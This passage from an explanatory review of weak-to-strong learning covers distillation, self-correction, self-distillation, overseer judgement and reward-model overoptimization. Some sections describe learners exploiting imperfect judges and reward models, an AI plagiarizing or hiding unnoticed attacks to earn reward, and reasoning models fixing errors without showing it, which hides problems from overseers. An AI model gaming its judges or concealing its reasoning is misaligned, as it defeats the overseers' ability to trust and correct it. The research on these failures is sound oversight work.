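| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-Code | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B-GRPO-Math | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 2.3 |
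| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 0.5 |

For the Qwen3 student, the gains from different teachers followed exactly the same order as the teachers' test scores, but for the R1-Distill student, stronger teachers tended to produce smaller gains. Teacher size predicted the gains poorly for both students. The R1-Distill student gained almost nothing from R1-Distill-7B, a larger model trained by the same recipe, but gained a lot from JustRL-1.5B, which is the student after more reinforcement learning.

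The successful teachers could help their students even with problems they had failed to solve themselves. Yang and colleagues repeated some of the training with two teachers, using either 7,000 problems that both had solved or 7,000 that both had failed. JustRL-1.5B raised its student's average by 4.4 points with the solved problems and 6.1 with the failed ones, while R1-Distill-7B produced no gain with either. JustRL-1.5B's student must have learned something more general than the solutions.

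Yang and colleagues argue that the student learned partly where to keep several options open. A model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, is low when only one continuation is likely and high when several are. The researchers compared the student's pattern of uncertainty with the teacher's on answers the student had written. The less similar the two patterns were before training, the more the student gained, with a rank correlation of 0.98 across ten student-teacher pairs. If mismatch were always harmful, less similar pairs should have gained less. Ten pairs is a small sample, but the researchers also tested the cause directly.

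In that experiment, the R1-Distill student learned from its own token preferences, rescaled so that its uncertainty at each position matched that of JustRL-1.5B. Without the rescaling, the student and teacher would have been identical, leaving nothing to learn. The student gained 2.2 points in 100 steps, compared with 4.8 when it learned from JustRL-1.5B itself. Because the rescaling changed one part of the mismatch without changing the ranking of possible tokens, the experiment is better evidence about causes than a comparison of teachers of different sizes.

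Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Discrepancy*, studied a 3-billion-parameter student that began as a merger of three specialists, in mathematics, programming and following instructions, and then learned from them. They measured the student's ability separately from how far its token probabilities differed from its teachers'. In mathematics, they estimated that the student matched or beat its teacher at 170 of 200 steps, yet the two models' token probabilities still differed. A developer who used that difference to decide how much teaching the student needed would have kept teaching it things that no longer improved it.

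A teacher can also give advice that only the teacher could carry out. A chess grandmaster may sacrifice a queen because she can see a forced win ten moves later, but a beginner who copies the sacrifice will probably just lose the queen. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, built a training method around this problem. For a token a that the teacher might choose after the text h, they define its advantage as

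$$A(h,a)=Q(h,a)-V(h).$$

A token's advantage is the student's expected score if it is given that token and writes the rest, minus its expected score if it also chooses that token itself. A queen sacrifice in chess, for example, can have a negative advantage for a beginner and a positive one for a grandmaster. Sabbaghi and colleagues reinforce the teacher's choices only where the advantage is positive, estimating it from the student's ordinary attempts. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 2.4 points over the other methods they tried. They also prove that plain imitation of a stronger teacher can lower a student's score.

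The mathematics of on-policy distillation also limits what a teacher can pass on at each step. Armandpour and colleagues show that in its common form, the push on each token is proportional to the probability the student already gives it. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5. The push is about thirty times as strong if the student gives it 0.25 as if the student gives it 0.001, even though the student has much further to go in the second case. This is a reason to keep the signal gap small, however capable the teacher is.

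Comparing a small teacher with a large one can't separate these explanations, because ability, style and uncertainty usually change together. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) suggests improving this comparison by sampling eight answers per problem from both the teacher and the student, then sorting the problems by whether the teacher does better. A teacher with a higher overall score may have no advantage on many of them.

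Armandpour and colleagues came close to varying the teacher's ability while holding its style fixed. In one condition, the 0.6-billion-parameter student acted as its own teacher after reading a solution by a 32-billion-parameter model. The solution came from the larger model, but the token probabilities were the student's own. On both BoolQ and MMLU, the alignment was at least as good as when the student had read one of its own correct solutions. On these tests, the much stronger model's knowledge did not seem too advanced for the small student. In a fuller experiment, a strong and a weak teacher would each write solutions in a familiar and an unfamiliar style, and the same student would be trained on each of the four sets.

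## How far can a model improve by learning from slightly better versions of its own answers?

A language model can sometimes produce somewhat better answers than its usual ones without a separate, stronger teacher. It can revise a draft, or write twenty answers and keep the one that most of them agree on. It can also spend more computation on each token, or answer after reading a hint, such as a worked solution.

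If the model then trains to give the better answer straight away, that answer becomes its usual one, and it can try to improve on it again. This is roughly iterated amplification without the human. The supervisor and learner are the same model, so there is no ability gap. The signal gap is whatever the revision, the vote, the extra computation or the hint added.

### Can a model correct itself?

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and two earlier OpenAI models criticize and rewrite their own work up to four times, without training. In one example, a program adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. The model's feedback is that the program is slow and a formula exists, and its next version uses n(n+1)/2. Across seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 points on average. Most of the gain came early. On a task that required fitting many given concepts into a sentence,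 the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, then 46.7, then 49.7.

Mathematics was the exception. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT from 74.8% to 75.0%. ChatGPT responded that everything looked good for 94% of its solutions, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of its wrong answers.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) found that revising its own answers could also make a model less accurate. On a sample of grade-school math problems from GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. Accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% when the researchers used an answer key to stop revision as soon as the answer was right, which is how some earlier studies had obtained their gains. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

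They also traced part of the improvement on the concept-fitting task to a vague first prompt. The feedback prompt described the task more fully, so the model was partly responding to better instructions. When they put those instructions in the first prompt, revision lowered the score from 81.8 to 75.1.

Models seem to have had trouble noticing errors rather than fixing them. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) found that models could correct a mistake once told where it was.

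Choosing among samples was more reliable. In a test by Huang and colleagues, ChatGPT scored 76.7% on GSM8K with a single answer and 88.2% with a majority vote over nine answers. Three copies of the model that debated one another, also producing nine responses in total, scored 83.0%. Voting doesn't require the model to spot errors. It works when wrong answers vary enough that the correct one is the most common, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake most of the time. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a similar advantage for voting on three test sets and proposes using the vote as a training signal.

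### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, worked out how much a model can gain by checking its own answers. Let J be the average score of a set of answers. The generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap}=J(\text{answers that pass the model's own check})-J(\text{all its answers}).$$

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and its check accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 36 right and 36 wrong, so the gap between the accuracy of the kept answers (50%) and that of all its answers (40%) is 10 points. If the check accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero, however strict the check was.

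Training on the answers it keeps improves the model by at least the gap in quality between those answers and its usual ones, minus whatever it loses in copying them. Anthony and colleagues similarly describe expert iteration in terms of how far the expert is ahead of the learner and how well the learner copies it. Here, the gap depends entirely on how well the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

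Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from models of many sizes. With nearly every method of checking, the smallest models had no gap on mathematics, even though they solved some of the problems. With the more stable methods, larger models closed a larger share of the distance to a perfect score. On trivia questions the gap stayed below one point at every size, presumably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't check it either.

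Checking a finished Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but it may still be hard for a particular model. On four-by-four puzzles, only the largest models improved meaningfully by selecting among their own answers. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of puzzles, and selection added 17 percentage points, while the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing.

They also let one model check another's answers. The gap grew with the checker's ability and shrank with the ability of the model being checked. These results favour using a stronger verifier where one is available.

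### What newer models do differently

The 2023 experiments prompted models that had no special training in self-correction. Developers have since trained models to correct themselves. *AhaPro* (2026) cites SCoRe, which uses multi-turn reinforcement learning to teach a model to revise its answers. Reasoning models now also check their work and backtrack as they write.

Some of this correction does not appear in the text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when errors were inserted into models' reasoning on GSM8K problems, models from the R1 family still reached the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases without correcting the error in the text. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. This helps accuracy but is a problem for an overseer who relies on reading the reasoning.

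Small models still struggle to improve on their own answers. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reports that, with earlier prompting methods, small models often turn correct answers into wrong ones. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model failed to improve by revising its own work, while models with 12 billion or more came closer to what they could achieve with true answers. A 4-billion-parameter model taught itself to get better at logic puzzles with two or three characters, but could not progress to puzzles with six to eight. The paper notes that other groups have seen self-improvement in models as small as 1.5 billion parameters, so the minimum size probably depends on the task and the model family.

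### How a model can teach itself with the solution in view

A hint avoids the problem of weak verification, because the model no longer has to work out which answer is right. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, used hints in this way in their version of on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher is, in the words of the review *One Symptom, Three Levers*, "no stronger than the student, only better informed". Their method has four steps:

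1. The student sees a problem, such as finding the slope of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2, and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, which is the same model, receives the problem and a reference solution (the derivative is 6x + 2, so the slope is 14), with an instruction to solve the problem in its own way.
3. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the student's answer and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The student does the same without the solution.
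4. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

The researchers kept the teacher fixed as a copy of the original model, which made training more stable. Self-distillation raised average accuracy on four mathematics competitions from 50.0% to 52.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model, from 48.3% to 50.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 28.8% to 30.0% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. GRPO, which scores only final answers, reached 51.3%, 49.6% and 30.5% on the same models. (These are each method's best scores from the first 1,500 steps.) The main advantage of self-distillation was that it needed fewer generated tokens, 8 to 12 times fewer than GRPO in the 4-billion-parameter test, because it gets feedback on every token of a single short attempt.

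### Why hints can teach a model to stop checking

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tried this kind of training on five thinking models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. All five got worse on three mathematics competitions. The largest drop was from 37.2% to 30.8%, or 17% in relative terms, and the smallest was from 61.2% to 60.4%.

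The researchers then gave the worst-affected model, Qwen3-1.7B, different teachers.

| Teacher | What the teacher sees | Student's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | The problem | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | The problem and a full solution | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | The problem and a full solution | 30.8% |

The larger teacher stopped helping once it could see the solution. Across the five models, a teacher that saw only the final answer did less harm than one that saw all the working, so the harm grew with the amount of information the teacher had and the student lacked. This suggests that a better-informed teacher is not always a better one.

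A likely reason is that a teacher with the solution has nothing to check. Suppose a student is halfway through a problem and uncertain about its last step. Writing "wait" and going back is sensible. But the teacher has the solution, so it gives "wait" a low probability, and training makes the student less likely to write it. At test time, the student is just as uncertain as before but more likely to continue without checking the step.

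Kaur and colleagues found this pattern in individual tokens. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the student began a correction with "but", a token to which the informed teacher gave about 330,000 times less probability than the student had. Training with the informed 8-billion-parameter teacher reduced the student's use of "wait" from 3.9 to 2.5 times per thousand tokens, while training with the same teacher without the solution left the rate almost unchanged. The damage appeared mainly when the models were allowed long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, because they wrote more concisely. With a limit of 32,000 or more, they matched the originals or did worse.

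These observations do not prove that lost self-checking caused the lower scores, as the researchers acknowledge. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tested this more directly by training models on 800 of their own solutions, generated with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. One reasoning model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 50% to 30%. That is a drop of only six problems, because AIME has 30, but the other three models' scores also fell. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) adds the safety concern that a model that has learned not to voice doubt may give wrong answers with unwarranted confidence. An overseer would then lose one of the easier signs that an answer needs checking.

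The gains that Zhao and colleagues reported don't necessarily conflict with these losses. They disclosed that they had accidentally left the formatting for Qwen3's thinking style out of the students' prompts, while including it in the teacher's. When Kaur and colleagues switched off thinking during training, their 4-billion-parameter model kept its original accuracy (59.0%, against 59.1%). With thinking on, accuracy fell to 53.2%. Self-distillation may be safe for short answers that already contain little self-checking.

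An informed teacher's lead over its student combines a difference in capability, which training can close, with a difference in information, whose effects the student can only mimic. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DOPD*, call confusing the two a "privilege illusion". In their experiments, giving hints only to the teacher made progress slightly faster at first but led to a decline later. To separate the two differences, they gave teacher and student the same hint and looked for tokens on which they still disagreed. Leaving out the fifth of tokens with the most disagreement cut the gain at step 100 by about half, while leaving out a random fifth made almost no difference. This method needs a separate teacher, because if teacher and student are the same model with the same hint, they agree on every token.

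### Did the solution teach anything?

Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, asked whether students learn from the reference solution at all. Their student, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with thinking mode off, averaged 35.6% on four mathematics tests. Its average rose to 59.5% with a teacher that saw the correct solution, 67.6% with a teacher that saw the solution to a different problem, and 60.3% with a teacher that used thinking mode and saw no solution.

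So the solution's content can't account for most of the improvement. The student may have recovered a way of reasoning that the model already had but wasn't using. The student's best scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a third competition were 71.9%, 61.7% and 42.2%. Kaur and colleagues tested the same model in thinking mode, before any further training, and it scored 75.8%, 70.0% and 44.8%. The two groups used different test settings, but on these figures the student doubled its average score and still did worse than the original model in thinking mode.

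Shrestha and Tessier could not settle the question by tracking how the student's predictions changed. The changes resembled the model's thinking mode more than the effect of the solution, but much of both resemblances also appeared in comparisons with unrelated problems. When they trained on science questions with the correct solution, the average gain was only about half a point.

### Does a better answer teach more?

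Extra computation can improve an answer without giving the teacher any information that the student lacks. Most language models pass each token through a stack of layers once. A looped model can repeat a block of its layers, so it can compute for longer with the same parameters.

Chen, Elsdon and Goksen (2026), in *Learning from Recurrence*, converted a 1-billion-parameter model in this way and prepared versions that used an average of 4, 8 or 32 passes. The 32-pass version scored 4.1% on GSM8K with one pass and 57.0% with all 32. They had this version answer 10,000 questions, then trained its repeated block on the answers without checking whether they were right. When tested at 32 passes, the updated model scored 62.9% if trained on 8-pass answers and 62.1% if trained on 32-pass answers. The 32-pass answers did slightly better on two other tests, so overall, using four times as much computation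 to produce the answers made almost no difference to what the model learned.

More computation did matter at the low end. In the four-pass version, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 62.7% after training on four-pass answers, but only to 59.3% after training on one-pass answers. Surprisingly, the one-pass answers helped even though they were worse than the model's usual four-pass answers, with an accuracy of only 40.9%. Practice in using the block may account for some of the gain, whatever the quality of the answers.

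A comparison with human solutions is the best evidence here for a small signal gap. Using the same 1,024 questions, Chen and colleagues trained the four-pass version either on its own answers or on correct solutions written by people. Accuracy rose to 60.5% with its own answers and fell to 55.0% with the human solutions. The human solutions were more accurate but probably much less like anything the model would write. Its own four-pass answers were close to what it would have written with less computation. At 95.6% of positions, the model's first choice of token was the same after one pass as after four, and most of the changes promoted a token already in the first-pass top five.

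The method doesn't help every looped model. Ouro, which another group built, improved with one pass but fell from 79.7% to 77.2% with four.

### What can two weak answers teach?

A learner that copies answers usually needs them to be at least as good as its own. In preference tuning, the learner instead sees two answers and trains to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference between the two answers (the delta) can teach the learner even if neither is as good as what it already writes.

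The simplest test used the number of bold headings in an answer as a stand-in for quality. The learner, a 3-billion-parameter model, wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| Copy answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Copying the examples pulled the learner down toward three headings. Learning from comparisons, which showed only that more headings were better, pushed it past any example it had seen, until nearly every word was a heading. Comparisons show which way to change but not when to stop, so learning from them is useful when more really is better but risky otherwise.

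In a second experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter relative. By design, it never saw an answer better than its own. Its average score over eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to copy its own answers lowered the score to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2. The gain of 0.4 points is small, but these two controls make it more convincing.

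In the largest experiment, Geng and colleagues repeated part of the training of Tülu 3, an openly developed 8-billion-parameter model. The original recipe took answers from much larger models and used GPT-4o to choose between them. Geng and colleagues instead always preferred the answer of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to that of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, without judging the answers themselves. The learner's average over eleven tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original recipe. The preferred Qwen model's average was 57.5, about the same as the learner's, but it scored 63.1 on the MATH test, where the learner scored 31.2. A pair of Llama models provides cleaner evidence, because the better one scored 75.7 on GSM8K, slightly below the learner's 76.0. Training the learner to prefer the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to those of the 1-billion-parameter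 one still raised its GSM8K score to 81.5.

A simplified mathematical model explains how this can work. Represent the correct rule as a direction in a space with many dimensions, and each model as an arrow of length one. Each weak model's arrow has a part along the correct direction, α, and a part that is error:

$$c=\alpha_c\theta^*+e_c,\qquad r=\alpha_r\theta^*+e_r,\qquad c-r=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)\,\theta^*+(e_c-e_r).$$

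Here c is the better of the two weak models, r is the worse one, and θ* is the correct direction. Preference tuning pushes the learner along c − r. If c has a component α of 0.5 along θ* and r has 0.3, the push has a component of 0.2 along θ*, even when the learner's own α is 0.8. The push also contains the weak models' errors, but in a space with enough dimensions these are usually almost unrelated to the learner's errors, so they do little harm at first. If training continues for too long, the learner absorbs the weak models' errors.

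The useful part of the push is proportional to (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²), where α₀ is the learner's own value. This product is 0.072 at α₀ = 0.8 and about 0.02 at α₀ = 0.95, so the learner gains less from the same pair of weak models as it improves. The argument fails if the difference between the weak models matches the learner's own mistakes, which is more likely when all three models have learned from similar text.

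### What stops the loop?

If a model's skill at checking stayed constant, self-improvement could go on for a long time. The model in the earlier example, which accepted 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, would go from 40% right answers to 50% in the first round, then to 60%, 69% and 77%. But when Song and colleagues ran the loop on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Part of the smaller models' gain in the first round came from learning to put their answers in the required format rather than from better reasoning.

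The gap probably closes because filtering removes the errors a model can recognise, leaving the wrong answers it mistakes for correct ones. Loss of variety makes this worse, because a model that gives the same answer every time has nothing to choose between and so has no gap, however well it can verify. Over successive rounds, the chance that at least one of a few attempts was correct rose, but the chance that at least one of many was correct fell. The models had stopped producing some rare right answers, probably because they had failed to recognise them.

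Better checking slows this loss. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) measured how similar a model's outputs were to one another, with higher scores meaning more repetition. Without a filter, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.64. With a filter on final answers it reached about 0.40, and with a check on the reasoning it was 0.35 after five rounds. The reasoning check initially accepted about 52% of solutions, compared with about 78% for the answer filter, and it removed solutions that reached the right number by bad reasoning.

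The choice of training problems also matters. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.05 and k = 256, this is above 99.99%. Raising p to 0.5 makes the model much more reliable but does not widen the range of problems it can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that ordinary pass/fail training narrows that range, and that training only on problems with no observed success widened it beyond the original model's on difficult tests. Those problems presumably had pass rates slightly above zero, since otherwise the model would have had nothing to learn from. A pass rate near one half is best for raising average accuracy quickly, but it may be the wrong target if the model is meant to keep finding new solutions.

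The limit set by the base model's existing abilities is the hardest to test, because nobody knows in advance what a model could do with ideal prompting. The trivia results show this limit most clearly, because choosing among its own answers can't teach a model new facts. Shrestha and Tessier's results suggest that some impressive gains also come from recovering abilities the model already had. Getting past this limit probably requires something from outside the model, such as a program that runs its code, an answer key, or a person.

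### How large should the step be?

Geng and colleagues came closest to measuring this. They paired seven Qwen models in all 21 combinations and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Learners improved more as the difference between the two answers grew to about 0.55 points, but larger differences added nothing. The better answer's quality mattered little once it matched the learner's. Two pairs made the learner worse. In both, the preferred answers came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from another model much stronger than the learner. They suspect that training then discouraged good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were better than the learner's own.

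The looped model shows a similar plateau. Neither experiment found that a model learns more from a small improvement than from a moderate one. The improvement has to be large enough to stand out from noise. Beyond that, its size matters less than whether the learner could have written the better answer with the information it will have at test time. An answer reached by longer computation meets that condition, but a solution written by a teacher that was given the answer may not, even if it differs from the student's by only a few tokens.

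## Is a slight lead enough to judge a learner's work reliably?

A model can learn from an answer that is only slightly better than its own, and sometimes it can write the better answer itself. Overseeing a model is harder than teaching it, because an overseer also has to notice when the model's work is worse than it looks.

Iterated amplification keeps the overseer slightly ahead of the learner in general ability. Christiano warned that this might not be enough, because a learner can be weaker overall and still know something about its own work that the overseer doesn't.

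### The informed oversight problem

Christiano's original example was plagiarism. Suppose a developer trains an AI system to write original stories, and an overseer reads each story and rewards the good ones. The learner could earn the reward by copying a story it has read. It needs to know only that one story, but the overseer might have to check every story the learner could have read to be sure the work is new. The overseer may therefore need to be much more capable than the learner.

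*Informed oversight*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives an example in which the overseer is smarter than the learner and still can't judge its work. The learner fills in a Sudoku grid that has many valid solutions, but hands in only part of it. The overseer wants to reward partial grids that can be completed. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions don't match the part it received, so they are little help in judging whether that part can be completed.

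In this case the learner can settle the matter by showing the rest of its grid. A comment under the entry points out that for some tasks there is a short proof that the work is bad but no short proof that it is good. Plagiarism seems to be one of these, because producing the original book would prove that the learner copied it, but there is no similarly simple way to prove that no such book exists. The overseer needs a way to get the evidence against the work, since a learner that copied has no reason to volunteer it.

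Christiano therefore wants the overseer to know everything the learner knows about how good a proposed action is. This has to hold on every question, because an overseer that does 10% better than the learner on average may still lack the one fact that matters on a particular question.

An overseer can meet the condition without understanding every part of the learner. Christiano's example is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Fitting the line by computer is much easier than doing it by hand, but the result probably contains no knowledge that the person using it lacks. Nobody can assume the same of a large neural network, because training gives it many ways of predicting what will work, and an overseer with the same data may not find all of them.

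### Should an overseer reject what it can't understand?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked Christiano in an online exchange why the overseer couldn't give a low score to any action whose rationale it did not understand. The learner would then do only what the overseer could follow, but amplification could make both more capable later.

Christiano replied that Dai's rule would sacrifice useful actions. Some actions have good results for reasons that are very hard to discover, and he thought it plausible that intelligent human behaviour depends heavily on such actions. Amplification may not make up the loss, because by the time the overseer understands why one action works, the learner may have found better ones that work for even more complicated reasons. A developer who followed the rule could fall behind competitors who did not.

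In an interview, Christiano described an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and permanently rule out a large range of things the system could do for them. That loss could be large. For example, if human experts had needed to understand every move before AlphaGo Zero could learn it, the program might never have become much better than they were.

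Dai then asked why the overseer couldn't approve actions that had worked well in the past, even if it didn't know why they had worked. Christiano answered that this brings the original problem back, because the learner may know that an action only appeared to work. Suppose a company rewards an AI system whenever the company finds no sign of an attack on its computers. The system earns the same reward whether there was no attack or the company failed to notice one.

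Dai also suggested that the learner explain its reasons. Christiano saw two difficulties. The overseer sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, which might require a second model to argue against the action. The learner may also rely on complicated patterns in its training data that no explanation would expose. Christiano doubted, too, that "only accept what we understand" was a clear rule, since people foresee only some of any action's consequences.

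Dai was still unsure whether the problem was real. His rule would be a reasonable precaution where mistakes are serious and good alternatives are easy to understand. How much it would sacrifice elsewhere depends on how many useful actions can't be explained in a way an overseer could follow.

### How many comparisons does a small difference take?

An overseer that knows everything relevant can still judge inconsistently. Suppose its score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. When it compares two answers, both errors affect the result, so the error in the difference has a standard deviation of √2 s. If one answer is better by 0.2s, the chance that it gets the higher score is

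$$F\left(\frac{0.2s}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)=F(0.14)\approx 0.56,$$

where F is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. A coin toss would be right almost as often. The overseer can repeat the comparison and go with the majority, but for small differences this takes many repetitions.

| Difference in quality | One comparison is right | Comparisons needed for a 95% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|
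| 0.1s | 53% | about 850 |
| 0.2s | 56% | about 210 |
| 0.5s | 64% | about 33 |
| 1s | 76% | 9 |
| 2s | 92% | 3 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. Ten improvements of 0.2s add up to one improvement of 2s, but confirming all ten separately would take about 2,100 comparisons, while confirming the single improvement would take three. Small steps therefore take many more comparisons to verify, even if they are easy to learn.

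Training does not need every judgement to be reliable, because it averages over many of them. Rad and colleagues found that random errors only slow training down, unless the checker is worse than chance. Unreliable judgements are a bigger problem when an overseer has to get a single decision right, such as whether a new model is safe to deploy. Repeating the judgement can help, but it removes only errors that vary from one judgement to the next. A judge that always overrates confident writing will make the same mistake in all 210 comparisons.

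A direct comparison can be much more accurate than this calculation suggests. Christiano's example is estimating how a cup of coffee affects Alice's life. An overseer could estimate how happy she will be in a year if she drinks it, separately estimate how happy she will be if she doesn't, and subtract. Each estimate depends on her job, her health and much else, so the errors would be much larger than any effect of the coffee. An overseer who compares the two futures directly can ignore everything they have in common.

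The same can happen with two answers to one question. If 90% of the variance of the judge's error is shared by both answers, that part cancels when the judge compares them, and the standard deviation of the error in the comparison falls from 1.41s to 0.45s. One comparison of answers that differ by 0.2s is then right about 67% of the time, and a reliable majority takes about 20 comparisons instead of 210.

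Comparisons also don't require people to score actions on a consistent scale, which Christiano thinks they have no hope of doing. He suggests having two agents propose different actions and rewarding each according to how its proposal compares with the other's. If neither agent can do better by changing its strategy, neither will propose anything clearly worse than an alternative it could have thought of. But people can usually carry out only one of the two actions, so they still have to guess how the other would have turned out.

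### What happens when a learner optimizes against an imperfect judge?

Unlike in the cases so far, the learner's answers in training depend on the judge's mistakes, because the learner moves toward whatever the judge scores highly, including bad answers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their judges were reward models, neural networks that learn from comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, then optimized the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter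 learner against each judge.

The true score rose at first and then fell, although the judge's own score kept going up. When the learner wrote n answers and the judge chose the best, the true gain followed

$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized answers and the learner's original ones. The coefficient α describes the early gain and β the later damage. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. Halving β would therefore let the learner move twice as far before the decline began, and would double the best gain it could reach.

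Larger judges had smaller values of β and generally did better across the whole range of sizes, from one four-hundredth of the learner's size to two and a half times its size. If judging worked best with a small lead, the best judge should have been only slightly larger than the learner.

The learner's size mattered less. A learner with 6 billion parameters started with a higher true score and gained less, but its true score peaked at about the same divergence as the smaller learner's. The gap between the judge's score and the true score was also about the same. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes. They did not think their models were capable enough to manipulate a judge deliberately, and they warned that the pattern might break down with models that are.

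Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the judge may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping. Random error alone would not explain the decline. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise with the same variance, and both follow a bell curve. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better than average, so the learner still improves, though by less than the judge's score suggests.

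Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the same pattern with newer models. They used a model with about 120 billion parameters as the reference judge and trained smaller judges, with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, on its scores. The learners had 4 billion to 8 billion parameters. When the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, most learners eventually received the highest possible score from them, but the reference judge's scores for those learners fell. With larger judges, the reference scores generally peaked higher and fell later, but no judge prevented the fall, even when it was more than three times the learner's size.

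The 14-billion-parameter judge had seemed reliable before training began. Its agreement with the reference judge on ordinary answers was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Training against a judge that chose between pairs of answers failed in the same way, even though that judge agreed with the reference judge 90% of the time. So a judge that does well on a fixed set of answers may become unreliable once a learner starts optimizing against it.

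Learners trained with judges that reasoned before scoring earned high scores from the reference judge. But Liu and colleagues inspected the answers and found that those scores did not reflect better work. The reference judge was about fifteen times the size of the learner they examined most closely, so even a large lead in size did not guarantee sound judgement.

More training data for the judge helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculated the most that a learner can gain on average from a given number of comparisons. In their mathematical model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the limit is

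$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

A judge trained on M comparisons has information about at most 2M different answers. At best, it can identify the best of those that are relevant to a given question. The best of m random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ is only about σ√(2 log m) above average, which grows very slowly with m. The learner's divergence from the original model, K, measures how hard it optimizes. Once K reaches roughly log(pM), where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to the question, optimizing harder brings little benefit and risks exploiting the judge's errors.

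Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and judges of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the highest true score closely followed the square root of log M, which grows by about 40% when the data grows 500-fold. For the smallest judge, log M itself fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain. The pattern also held when they added noise that changed about a third of the labels, which supports the view that random errors alone do not make training fail.

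Another option is to retrain the judge as the learner changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that if a learner covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh judge at each stage, reinforcement learning should raise the final true score by an additional

$$\beta d\log k.$$

The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, and the paper does not test it. It is one of the better arguments for small steps in oversight, because each judge only has to be reliable near the learner's current answers. But every new judge needs accurate labels for those answers, so retraining the judge will not help if they have become too difficult for people to assess.

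### Do similar models make good judges?

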